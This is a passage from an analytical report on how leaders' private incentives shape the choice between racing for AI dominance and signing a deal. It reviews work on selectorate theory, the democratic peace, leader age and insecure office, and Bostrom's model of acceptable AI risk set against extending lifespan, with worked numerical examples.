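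A leader who was enriched by victory and could use AI to watch everyone could purge insiders at less risk. Suppose an insider expects a one-in-five chance of a purge that wipes out everything gained from winning, and no such danger under a deal. The chance of victory the insider needs to prefer racing to a deal then rises from 74% to 93%. Once the chance of a purge passes about one in four, even certain victory isn't enough. Scott Gehlbach, a political scientist, describes a formal model of dictators and their right-hand men that gives insiders another reason to worry. In the model, personalist autocracies with little sharing of power emerge when the rewards of holding power are large.

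The terms of a deal can also make insiders more cautious. If the deal left the ruler with half of the spoils to hand out, perhaps as licences or contracts for AI services at home, the 1,000 insiders would again prefer a race only if their odds were about 93% or better. Drexler's point about an even split between countries also applies to cliques. A deal that gave all its benefits directly to the public would be fairer, but a narrow coalition would have less reason to sign it.

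This restraint is weaker if insiders value rank or control for its own sake. To overcome it at even odds, the 1,000 insiders would have to value supremacy as much as a further 91-fold rise in wealth, and it is hard to believe that many people do. At 70% odds they would have to value it only as much as a 75% rise, so the restraint weakens as their side pulls ahead, as it does with a single leader.

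### Does coalition size explain what governments do?

This matters only if coalition size affects policy. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the book that made the theory famous, tested it against data on taxes, schooling, health, corruption and many other outcomes, and coalition size appeared to predict almost all of them. But Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in the book's statistical analysis.

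Democracies have large coalitions, so it is hard to tell whether good policy comes from coalition size or from something else about democracy, such as a free press. In the book's data, the correlation between coalition size and democracy was about 0.8. The usual approach is to put both into the same regression, so that each estimate reflects only the variation the two don't share. The book instead replaced democracy with a residual, the part of it that coalition size and the selectorate couldn't predict. This attributed all of the overlap to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that it biases the estimate for coalition size exactly as leaving democracy out would, which is known as omitted-variable bias.

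When Clarke and Stone reran the regressions with democracy itself included, 33 of the 70 results for coalition size either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, according to the book, people live almost 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, but Clarke and Stone found this estimate to be more than four times too large. They also found that larger coalitions went with lower government spending, the reverse of the original result.

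The theory's creators, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), replied in the same journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests without it, controlling for other elements of democracy. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. The two teams disagree about which elements of democracy should count as separate from coalition size. Competitive elections are much of the reason a leader needs many supporters, so a test can control for too many elements of democracy or too few.

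However, a better regression can't fix a poor measure of coalition size. In the 2003 book, coalition size took only five values, which its authors derived from general data on political institutions and themselves called "crude and primitive". In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson argue that the problem is worst for autocracies, because it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate where no working institutions govern who takes power next. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

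Researchers have since tried other ways to count supporters. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, use the population shares of ethnic groups with and without political power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a finer measure from V-Dem, a project that collects expert ratings of political systems. It generally predicted 30 measures of what governments provide better than eight common indicators of regime type did, including among autocracies alone and among democracies alone. This is the best statistical evidence for the theory so far, because a measure that merely stood in for democracy should predict poorly among autocracies alone. However, the evidence concerns ordinary spending and services, which are very different from the choice between a global settlement and a race.

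Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Throne*, measured coalitions more directly by asking roughly 1,000 country experts which groups each regime between 1789 and 2020 depended on. A group counted if it supported the regime and could endanger it by withdrawing that support. Democracies had larger coalitions on average, but autocracies varied widely. China in the 2000s scored about 1.7 on the resulting scale, slightly above the typical democracy's 1.6, and Russia scored above 2 between 2004 and 2008. By this measure, neither country then had the small coalition that selectorate theory would predict.

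The experts were judging who keeps the regime going, which is a broader question than who could remove its leader. The difference matters a great deal for China, where the coalition could be the Central Committee, with about 200 full members in a party of around 100 million, or could include officials, business and the urban middle class, and run to many millions. In the trillion-dollar example, 200 insiders with $100 million each would race at odds of about 64%, while a coalition of 100 million ordinary supporters would need odds of 99%. Until researchers agree on whom to count, they can't use the theory to tell which of these is closer to the truth.

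### Could a few insiders hold a ruler back?

In the 2008 version of the model, the leader loses power if a single member of the coalition defects to a rival. Real insiders need others to act with them. A general who objects to a reckless policy has to find out, without being caught, whether other generals and party officials agree, and then trust them to act. In *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (2022), Kaire argues that this is much easier in a small, united group. Contrary to selectorate theory, he expects dictators to face effective limits only when they share power with a few people.

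Kaire scored 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017 on how much power the elite held and how united it was. He multiplied unity by power before adding it to the total, because a united elite with no power can do nothing. His example is North Korea, where the leader leaves very little power to others and a single party holds nearly all of it. In Mexico, the ruling party had long been able to restrain its presidents. Reforms in 1977 and 1983 widened the ruling coalition by letting in opposition parties and strengthening local governments, and the presidents who followed pushed aside union and oil bosses they had once needed. One of them, Miguel de la Madrid, recalled that his power "kept increasing" as new groups came in. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, Robert Mugabe relied on his party and the army to crush rivals, and both grew strong enough to remove him in the end.

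The statistical evidence is consistent with this. Stronger elites were associated with better human rights records, and Kaire's measure predicted those records better than two earlier measures that focused mainly on how widely dictators shared power. But this evidence is about repression, and insiders who object to being arrested at home may still support coercing other countries.

Narrow coalitions also seem less dependable than the loyalty argument suggests. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reports that regimes with larger and more varied support last longer. For an otherwise average regime, the yearly risk of collapse falls from about 10% with one supporting social group to under 4% with ten or more. This finding is compatible with selectorate theory, which concerns how long leaders last, because an autocrat can hold office for decades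 in a regime that ends with him. Still, a ruler who depends on one group has to worry about losing its support. If that group has its own soldiers or money and sees the odds as the 1,000 insiders do, it could stop a race that the ruler wants. If the ruler has already broken the group's power, he can race at odds that would appal the people who helped him take office.

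## Are leaders who answer to voters more cautious, or only choosier?

Elected leaders may gamble on a race for dominance even though voters can remove a president more easily than generals can remove a dictator, and even though failed wars take voters' lives and taxes. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) used an early version of selectorate theory to explain why democracies rarely fight each other but do fight other states. In its model, elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, but they put more into winning the wars they do fight than autocrats would.

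### Why a large coalition needs a victory

A leader in the model first chooses between fighting and negotiating. A leader who fights then decides whether to put extra resources into the war or give them to supporters as private goods. The model treats victory as a public good. After the war, the supporters decide whether to keep the leader.

Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spare. Spending it on the war would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and victory is worth $10,000 to each citizen, so the extra effort is worth $2,000 to each. A dictator with 1,000 supporters could instead give them $1 million each, and they would much rather have the money. An elected leader with 10 million supporters could give them only $100 each, so they would rather have the better chance of victory. A leader who wants to please the winning coalition, W, therefore spends the money on the war if

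(increase in chance of winning) × (value of victory to each supporter) > (money available) / W

In this example, that happens once the coalition has more than 500,000 members.

In the same example, defeat is more dangerous for an elected leader. If the war goes badly, the dictator's supporters each miss out on $10,000, but they still have their $1 million and might lose it under a new ruler. The elected leader's supporters miss out on the same $10,000 but have only $100 to lose by switching to a rival.

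An elected leader therefore wants better odds before starting a war. A leader who values a settlement at 50, victory at 100 and defeat at 0 would fight if the chance of winning were above 50%. If defeat also meant losing an office worth 100, the chance would have to be above 75%. But the risk of losing office hardly matters to a leader with a 95% chance of winning, since it lowers the expected value of fighting only from 95 to 90.

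Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, points out that these results depend heavily on the assumption that the winning coalition can't keep the gains of victory for itself. A ruler's insiders might keep much of the gain from AI dominance. If victory gave each of the dictator's 1,000 supporters an extra $10 million, the extra effort would be worth about $2 million to each, and they too would want the dictator to spend the billion on the war.

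### Racing from ahead

If the model is right, a democracy may hold back from an evenly matched AI race but race harder than an autocracy when it thinks it is ahead. Its readiness to spend also improves its odds of winning, which can make it want a race it would otherwise have avoided.

In Forethought's example, a country prefers an even split of the gains until its chance of achieving dominance reaches about 92%. Suppose the leading country has an 85% chance with ordinary effort and a 95% chance with an all-out effort. A government unwilling to make the all-out effort would prefer the even split, while a willing one would prefer to race, even if the effort used up a tenth of the country's resources whether it won or lost. Cautious citizens would make the same choice, so this result doesn't depend on leaders' private payoffs. The weaker country could still prevent the race by offering the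 leading country about 57% of the total.

Fear of defeat may also restrain leaders less in an AI race than in a war. Voters can see casualties and lost territory. They may not see that a company has skipped safety tests until something goes wrong, and they may never learn which country was ahead at the time. But a president who signs a deal can be blamed for falling behind as soon as a rival announces a better model.

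### Do democracies win the wars they start?

Reiter and Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) found that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. Jonathan Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* cites a figure of 93% from their work for wars that democracies started. Reiter and Stam attribute much of this success to elected leaders' fear of the voters. Autocrats are safer in office after a defeat, so they sometimes start wars they will probably lose if the prize is tempting enough, and dominance in AI would be a very tempting prize.

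In an earlier article, *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, Reiter and Stam distinguish good choices from good fighting. If democracies only choose their wars better, they should win more often only in wars they start, whereas better fighting should also help them in wars that others start. Reiter and Stam found an advantage in both cases, so democracies seemed to choose better and fight better. But their book credits the fighting advantage to soldiers who show more initiative, and rejects the idea that democracies get more resources out of their economies. This counts against the 1999 model's claim about effort. The evidence for choosiness is better. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, cites findings that democracies become more likely to start conflicts as the balance of power shifts in their favour.

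*How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (Downes 2009) challenged this record. Reiter and Stam had left draws out of their main analysis, but a leader who fears the voters should want to avoid a long stalemate as well as a defeat. In Downes's data for 1816 to 1990, which Caverley reproduces, democracies won 24 times, drew 7 times and lost 8 times. That is a 75% success rate without the draws and 62% with them, against 40% for other states. When Downes also included countries that joined wars already under way, democracies still won somewhat more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The record is therefore much weaker evidence than the 93% figure suggests, though with so few democracies in the data, there could still be a real difference.

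It is also unclear whether voters punish defeat. In *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), Reiter and Downes draw opposite conclusions from the same study by the political scientist Hein Goemans. Reiter emphasises that elected leaders who lose wars are more likely to be forced out illegally, and so to face prison, exile or death. Downes replies that Goemans found no such increase in removals by election or other regular procedures, and that leaders removed by a coup are not answering to voters.

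Downes's main example of a bad choice is President Lyndon Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War. Senior officials expected a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson feared that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy the Great Society, his programme of social legislation. According to Downes, Johnson had decided on a sustained bombing campaign by December 1964 and was waiting for an incident to justify it. When Vice-President Hubert Humphrey advised him in February 1965 to reduce the American presence, he excluded Humphrey from further discussions.

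Reiter answers that officials thought the odds were moderate rather than hopeless, and that the escalation was popular. His theory allows that leaders may start a war because they expect to win it or because the public wants it. Downes objects that such a theory can explain almost any war. Either way, the case shows how a private payoff, here a domestic programme, can give an elected leader a reason to fight at bad odds. A president who expected to be blamed for "losing" AI to China could be in the same position.

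### Evenly matched opponents

The political scientist Andrew Bausch used a simulation to test the 1999 theory under more controlled conditions. According to Peace Science Digest's *Democracies, Domestic Politics, and War*, he paired imaginary democracies and autocracies with equal resources and let their leaders choose between diplomacy and war. About 70% of disputes between two autocracies led to war, compared with nearly a third of those between an autocracy and a democracy and 2.5% of those between two democracies. Democratic leaders spent almost twice as much on their wars and won nearly two thirds of those against autocracies.

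Adding democracies did not reduce wars, however, until about 60% of the countries were democratic. If the risk of war for each kind of pairing had stayed the same, replacing half the autocracies with democracies would have cut the share of disputes that led to war from 70% to about 35%. The leaders must therefore have behaved differently as the mix of countries changed.

The simulation supports the claim that elected leaders avoid evenly matched contests. They chose diplomacy 98% of the time against autocracies, while autocrats chose it 74% of the time against democracies. But because both sides always had equal resources, the simulation can't show what a democracy does when it is ahead, which is the more worrying case for AI.

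Elected leaders' reluctance to fight doesn't always produce peace, even between two democracies. In selectorate theory, the democratic peace can disappear once one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because that side will exploit the other's reluctance. In an example made up for this report, two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it by force. War would cost the first country 10 and the second between 0 and 40, with every amount equally likely, and only the second country knows its own cost. The first country does best on average by demanding 65. The second will accept if war would cost it more than 15, so the risk of war is 37.5%.

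Suppose both countries are democracies, and their leaders' fear of losing office doubles every cost. The first country then does best by demanding 80. The risk of war is still 37.5%, because the second country will accept worse terms than before but the first asks for more. If only the second country is a democracy, the first demands 85 and the risk rises to about 44%. If only the first is a democracy, it demands 60 and the risk falls to 25%. A democracy known to fear an AI race may therefore face harsher demands from an autocracy.

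### When the democracy is the bolder side

Fearon gives another reason not to assume that the autocrat is always more willing to fight. A defeated autocrat may lose everything, while the citizens of a defeated democracy mostly face higher taxes. With diminishing marginal utility, this difference can make the democracy more aggressive.

Suppose one country is ruled by a king, another is a democracy, and each earns 100 a year. The king takes 50 in tax, spends 25 of it on an army and keeps 25. The democracy's citizens also pay 25 for an army and keep 75. If the king wins a war between them, he can tax both countries and no longer needs an army, so he keeps 100. If he loses, he has 1 left. If the democracy wins, its citizens no longer need an army and keep all 100. If it loses, the king's taxes leave them with 50.

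This assumes that the citizens treat the people they conquer as equals. Fearon also considers "colonialist" democracies, which tax the conquered country and share the money among their own citizens. In the example, victory would then leave the citizens with 150. The table shows the minimum chance of winning at which each side prefers war to an armed peace, if the war costs nothing.

| Utility curve | King | Democracy that treats the conquered as equals | Colonialist democracy |
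|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 24% | 50% | 25% |
| Square root | 44% | 54% | 31% |
| Logarithm | 70% | 58% | 37% |

The king is much bolder than the fair-minded democracy if utility is linear, but more cautious if it is logarithmic. The colonialist democracy is bolder than the fair-minded one in every case.

Even the fair-minded democracy has something to gain from war, because if it wins, it no longer has to pay for its defense. Citizens with no wish to exploit China could similarly want dominance in AI to end the race. If they also expected to keep the profits of dominance, they would accept much worse odds of winning.

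### When someone else pays

So far we have assumed that citizens share the cost of a war equally. But in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Caverley argues that the median voter, the person in the middle of the income scale, may pay much less than an equal share, and will then support wars that are bad for the country as a whole.

Suppose a war would cost $1,000 per citizen and bring each of them benefits worth $800. The country would be better off without it. But if people pay tax in proportion to their income, and the median voter earns two thirds of the average, she pays only about $667 and gains $133. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, she has a political bias of about 1.5. A leader who did what the median voter wanted would start the war, even with no private payoff.

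The argument depends on money replacing soldiers, since a poorer voter's life is as much at risk in battle as a richer one's. Caverley told the journalist Joshua Holland that high-tech war had become "an exercise in check-writing rather than social mobilization" (*Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?*, 2014). In his book, Caverley gives the example of France's war in Algeria. Between the end of 1955 and 1957, the number of French troops there rose two and a half times, but spending rose eightfold, and exemptions spared most of the middle class from service. In a 2011 American poll, half of respondents thought the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had made very little difference to their lives.

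These figures show that voters can be shielded from a war's costs, but not that this makes them support more wars. Caverley tests that claim with opinion surveys and with case studies of Britain, the United States and Israel. In a discussion of the book, Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016) praise this research but doubt that the median voter has so much control. Lake, a political scientist, notes that the theory of taxation behind the argument has done poorly in studies of other policies. Sales and payroll taxes fall on ordinary earners, and rich people can influence policy through campaign donations or by threatening to move their money abroad. Lake also expects autocracies to remain more aggressive, because a rich ruling group can tax the poor to pay for a war or force them to fight in it.

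AI fits part of Caverley's argument well. Developing it takes chips, electricity and a few highly paid researchers, not conscripts. Private investors, who are richer than the median voter, provide much of the money, but they expect to own the profits. If a race cost $1,000 per person and produced $800 per person in benefits, and the median voter paid only $200 but received only $80, she would be right to oppose it.

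Some costs are also hard to pass on to the rich. AI could replace the median voter's job or raise her electricity bill, and an accident with a very powerful system could kill her as easily as it could kill a rich person. Caverley's argument therefore applies best when voters see the race as a matter of money and national security, and much less well once they think about their own jobs and safety.

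### The United States in the lead

The United States is a natural test of these ideas because it is a democracy whose leaders believe they are ahead. Its official statements have favoured racing for several years. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI that matches the best humans at most mental tasks, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. They also report that, around the time some heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump insisted that the United States was ahead of everyone, including China, and would stay there.

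A choosy government would behave this way if it thought it had a strong lead. This is weak evidence, though, because few presidents would admit to being behind, and a president who wanted a deal would also claim to be negotiating from strength.

Choosing carefully also requires good information. Reiter and Stam credit democracies with open debate and honest military advice, which help leaders judge their chances. Leaders in an AI race have less of both. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides may believe they are likely to win. Companies and governments also keep much of the important information secret. Reiter accepts that leaders who plan in secret can miss the debate that would expose a foolish war. A democracy could therefore misjudge its lead and race at odds its voters would reject.

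Elections may not correct the mistake. Reiter and Stam think that voters punish leaders less for failing than for ignoring public feeling at the time of the decision. A president would then have reason to race if racing was popular that year, even if the likely result was a disaster ten years later. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders writes in her review of Caverley's book that most voters pay little attention to foreign policy, which leaves presidents a good deal of freedom. Americans' poll answers about AI will restrain a president only if those opinions affect how they vote. Trump can't be elected president again, so voters can punish only his party.

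That freedom leaves room for private interests. The economist Christopher Coyne, another reviewer, argues that voters set broad limits on policy while interest groups shape the details. His example is the arms company Northrop Grumman, which used lobbyists and political connections to keep one version of its Global Hawk drone in production, although it had flaws and members of the Air Force had suggested dropping it. AI companies have similar reasons to influence policy. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions might well serve the country, but they would also help Meta.

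Officials can have a financial stake too. Federal law generally bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own investments unless they receive a waiver, but it exempts the president and vice-president. An official with shares in AI companies could reasonably argue that industry experience is useful and that owning shares doesn't make their advice wrong.

Shares can rise as soon as the government loosens the rules or signs a contract, whether or not the country wins the race. How much such a stake sways an official depends on the country's odds of winning. Suppose an official values the country's fortunes as a citizen does in Forethought's example, and values personal wealth on the same logarithmic scale. At even odds, the official would prefer racing only if it made them about fifty times richer than a deal would. At 90% odds, about 25% richer would be enough.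 An ordinary share portfolio could therefore change an official's mind if the United States were far ahead, but would be unlikely to in a close race.

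## Do old age, insecure office and short horizons make leaders gamble?

A lead in AI could shape a country's position for decades, but the leader who decides whether to race for it may have only a few years left to live or a few months left in office. Old age, insecure office and fear of what happens after leaving office can each change how a leader judges a gamble. A leader may face all three, but they affect decisions in different ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

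### Do older leaders start more fights?

Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, compared leaders' ages with military disputes in more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, older leaders were more likely to start disputes and to escalate them. The pattern was strongest in regimes that fall between democracy and autocracy. In personalist regimes, where one person controls appointments and policy, the relative risk of conflict instead fell as the ruler aged.

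A correlation like this can mislead because countries don't choose their leaders at random. If voters prefer an experienced candidate when they expect trouble abroad, older leaders will preside over more conflicts without causing them. To avoid this problem, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, studied very close elections between candidates of very different ages. Luck largely decides such elections, so countries where the older candidate barely won should otherwise resemble those where the younger one did. The countries that elected the older candidate were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The difference was larger in established democracies, and in presidential systems where the leader's party also controlled the legislature, which is where a leader's own character should matter most.

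For democracies, the close elections are better evidence. The 100,000 pairs are also less impressive than they sound, because each leader is paired with every state that the researchers matched to the leader's own. But close elections provide no evidence about dictators, who don't hold them. For personalist rulers, the only evidence here is the older study, which also associates age with relative caution.

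As *Seeing Like a District* explains, comparisons of close elections estimate the effect of electing one type of leader instead of another. Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show what ageing does to a person, because older candidates may also have more experience or different politics. Politics does seem to matter, since *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019), an earlier study of close presidential elections, found that electing right-wing candidates made states more aggressive.

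Historical examples of risk-taking are easy to find among both young and old leaders. Bertoli and his colleagues mention the Austrian emperor Franz Josef, who at 23 broke with Russia during the Crimean War against the advice of the 80-year-old Prince Metternich. They blame that decision for the rivalry that led him into the First World War, but he was 83 when he entered that war.

Neither study isolates leaders close to death. A 60-year-old candidate who beats a 40-year-old can still expect to live about two more decades. Advanced AI might also give the winner a longer life, which no past war offered.

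### Nothing left to lose

Leaders *gamble for resurrection* when they take a bad bet because they are about to lose office and only a win would save them. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in 1994. Suppose a president is fighting a war that is going badly. Settling now would be worth 0 to the country. Escalating has a 30% chance of a victory worth 50 and a 70% chance of a defeat worth −50, for an average of −20. The president values these outcomes as a citizen does, but also values staying in office at 100.

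A president who escalates has a 10% chance of winning the war and keeping office, and will lose office if defeated. If settling would give the president an 80% chance of keeping office, the president settles and the war ends. If settling would give only a 5% chance, the president escalates, even though the odds of winning the war are the same in both cases.

Voters often know less than the president about how a war is going, so they have to judge by results. If they never punished failure, leaders would start more reckless wars. But the threat of punishment also gives a leader who is already failing a reason to keep fighting.

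In Forethought's example, where a deal gives each side half of the resources, a weak hold on office matters most when the leader is ahead. Suppose a leader who races keeps office only by winning. With a 90% chance of winning and an 80% chance of staying in office after a deal, a leader would race only if office were worth as much to them as a tenfold rise in wealth. If the chance of staying in office after a deal were 10%, office would have to be worth only as much as a one-third rise. With the same 10% chance but even odds of winning the race, it would have to be worth as much as a 17,000-fold rise. Desperation to stay in office is therefore unlikely, by itself, to start an evenly matched race, at least among leaders who judge the odds correctly.

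The best-known evidence from elections concerns American presidents. In 1995 the economists Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides argued that a president with a poor economic record has a reason to show voters some other skill, such as winning a war. They found that the chance of the United States starting or escalating a conflict was over 60% in years when a president sought re-election in a weak economy, and about 30% in other years. The gap is large, but the evidence covers one country and few presidents.

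Other evidence fits less well with the idea that insecure office is the main cause of aggression. If it were, leaders should become more aggressive as their time runs out. Bertoli and colleagues found that electing a candidate from a challenger party made a country much more likely to start disputes, particularly in the first year of the term, when the next election was furthest away. A 2003 study by the political scientists Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders became less likely to start international crises as their risk of losing office grew.

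Racing for AI dominance is also a slow way for a leader to stay in office. Data centres take years to build, which is too long for a president who expects to lose an election in six months. The gamble makes more sense near the end of a race, when a leader could skip a few months of safety tests and announce a victory before the vote.

### When losing office means prison

Some defeated rulers are imprisoned, exiled or killed. In the war example, suppose the president counts going to prison as a loss of 100. If prison follows only a defeat, escalating is worth −60 and settling is still worth 5, so the president settles. If losing office after a settlement also means prison, settling is worth −90, and the president escalates. Severe punishment for defeat therefore restrains a leader only if settling brings a milder punishment.

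Goemans's theory of how wars end, set out in *War and Punishment* (2000), builds on this point. He argued that a dictator who represses opponents thoroughly can survive a modest defeat, and that an elected leader who loses office usually stays alive and free. Rulers of regimes in between face the worst choice, because a small loss may bring the same punishment as a disaster. His main example was Germany in the First World War, whose leaders feared that a disappointing peace would bring revolution and raised their war aims as their prospects got worse.

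In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans later argued that insecure leaders behave so differently because they expect to lose office in different ways. Leaders who expect to leave through elections or other regular procedures, they wrote, have little to gain from conflict, while those who fear a coup or a revolution have little to lose. This fits their earlier finding about insecure leaders, most of whom face nothing worse than retirement. It fits less well with the election-year pattern that Hess and Orphanides found.

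In the AI race, the theory suggests that a ruler may gamble if he could be overthrown for signing a deal. If hardliners would treat an even split as treason, he would personally lose about as much from the deal as from defeat, and only the country's losses would give him a reason for restraint. But fear of a coup can also keep a ruler from racing, since he may want money and loyal troops at home more urgently than a lead over a foreign rival.

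### When supporters expect the ruler to die

Illness can weaken a ruler's hold on office as well as shorten their life. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) applies selectorate theory to ailing rulers. Supporters' loyalty depends on future payments, so those who think the ruler is dying begin to look for their next patron and may back a rival or stand aside during an uprising.

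In the earlier example, a healthy ruler could keep the coalition loyal with about 20% of revenue, but he would need about 44% if supporters thought he had a 30% chance of dying each year.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect an ailing ruler to seek wider support by making the regime more accountable, since most of the drawbacks will fall on the successor. But they expect a ruler who mainly fears a coup to purge insiders and narrow the coalition. They estimated each leader's risk of coup and revolution from health, experience, the economy and existing institutions. These estimates predicted changes in institutions at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. Where both risks were high, leaders had to guess which was worse, and institutions became very unstable.

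The study covers domestic institutions, so it bears only indirectly on an AI race. By the earlier argument about coalition size, wider support should make a race less attractive and a purge should make it more attractive. Medicine that visibly restored an old ruler's health would also restore much of his supporters' loyalty. But it could alarm his heirs, who have reason to be patient only while they expect him to die.

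### What risk is a longer life worth?

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks how much of that risk people alive today should accept if AI could also cure ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

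(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. To allow for differences in the quality of life, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of each year. The condition is then

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Age makes little difference when the gain is this large. The acceptable risk rises from 97% for a person with 40 years left to 99% for a person with 10. Age would matter more if AI added only 20 years. A person with 40 years left would then accept a risk of up to one third, and a person with 10 years left would accept up to two thirds.

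Most of the conflict between old and young is about timing. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die while they wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the remaining risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. Someone who wants to live as long as possible should launch once that risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% yearly chance of dying. The table, which is this reference's own calculation, instead uses rough American figures for men of different ages.

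| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Acceptable risk if safety work cuts it by 10% a year | Acceptable risk if safety work halves it each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 74 | 3.5% | 24% | 5% |
| 80 | 6% | 36% | 8% |

A selfish 80-year-old would launch at a risk at least 30 times higher than a selfish 30-year-old would accept. This difference would exist even without a private fortune or love of power. Old citizens share an old ruler's interest, but they don't decide when to launch.

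In Bostrom's fuller models, the best policy is usually a short pause of months or a few years once a system is capable enough to launch, because researchers can learn most about safety when they have the real system to test. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he also warns that if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, each new group could find its own reasons for delay.

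However, a ruler who hopes AI will extend his life wants it soon, which doesn't necessarily require his country to dominate it. He has no reason to care whether a cure comes from his own country's AI, a rival's or a joint project, provided he can get it. Medical knowledge spreads fairly easily, so an old ruler might gladly accept a deal that shared AI's benefits and brought them soon.

An old leader has more reason than a young one to refuse a deal that slows AI down. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that a deal would delay the launch by five years and cut the risk to 10%. The deal raises a 30-year-old's chance of surviving to enjoy the results from 80% to about 89%. It lowers an 80-year-old's chance from 80% to about 66%, because he has at least a one-in-four chance of dying during the delay. An old leader would also have a reason to race if he thought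 a rival who won would deny him treatment or depose him.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and thinks mostly about their well-being. Many people also care about future generations, and extinction would mean there were none. Bostrom says that he has left future people for later work and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom finds this too convenient, since politicians could still treat the numbers as advice.

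Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He suspects that few would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He didn't survey anyone, but his guess fits how people behave. Bostrom himself says that few would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and immediate death.

Bostrom allows for this caution with a gently curved utility function, and takes the amount of curvature from health economics. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. A sharper curve can lower it much further. If utility rose with the tenth root of lifespan, which is close to a logarithm, a person with 40 years left would accept a risk of about 30%, and one with 10 years left about 39%. So Bostrom's claim that substantial caution wouldn't change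 the overall picture holds for his curve but not for sharper ones.

Bostrom's use of averages is a bigger problem when a ruler is deciding. He notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If a launch killed 97% of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Hardly anyone would call that an improvement, but a ruler who was sure of surviving could find it very attractive.

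The most practical objection here concerns consent. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but that builders of superintelligence should at least have the support of a solid majority. Without such a requirement, a few people in their seventies could decide whether to build it based on their own life expectancy.

### Three leaders aged 73 to 80

In December 2026 Donald Trump is 80, Vladimir Putin is 74 and Xi Jinping is 73. At a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi and Putin talking about longer lives. Putin's interpreter said that people could grow younger, and perhaps become immortal, by having organs transplanted repeatedly. Xi replied that, according to some predictions, humans might live to 150 this century. Putin later confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject.

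Suppose a 73-year-old with 12 years left to live believed that AI would let him reach 150. By Bostrom's simple test, he would accept up to an 84% risk of immediate death. A 33-year-old with 45 years left and the same belief would accept up to 62%. These figures apply to people who care only about their own life expectancy. No public evidence shows that Xi, Putin or Trump sets AI policy this way.

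The conversation is weak evidence even of a motive. Two men in their seventies made small talk about organ transplants and biotechnology, not superintelligence. A leader who expects such treatments to prolong his life should be more patient about AI. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence. It might make sense for them to wait 50 years to launch a much safer system, since most could expect to be alive to benefit.

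Trump can't run again and leaves office in January 2029, so he can't be gambling to win another election. Xi and Putin have no fixed date for leaving and can't be sure of a safe retirement, so Goemans's argument applies more to them. The reversal Horowitz and his colleagues found in personalist regimes is some reason to expect such rulers to become more cautious as they age, but the data cover ordinary military disputes.

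### Children, legacy and party

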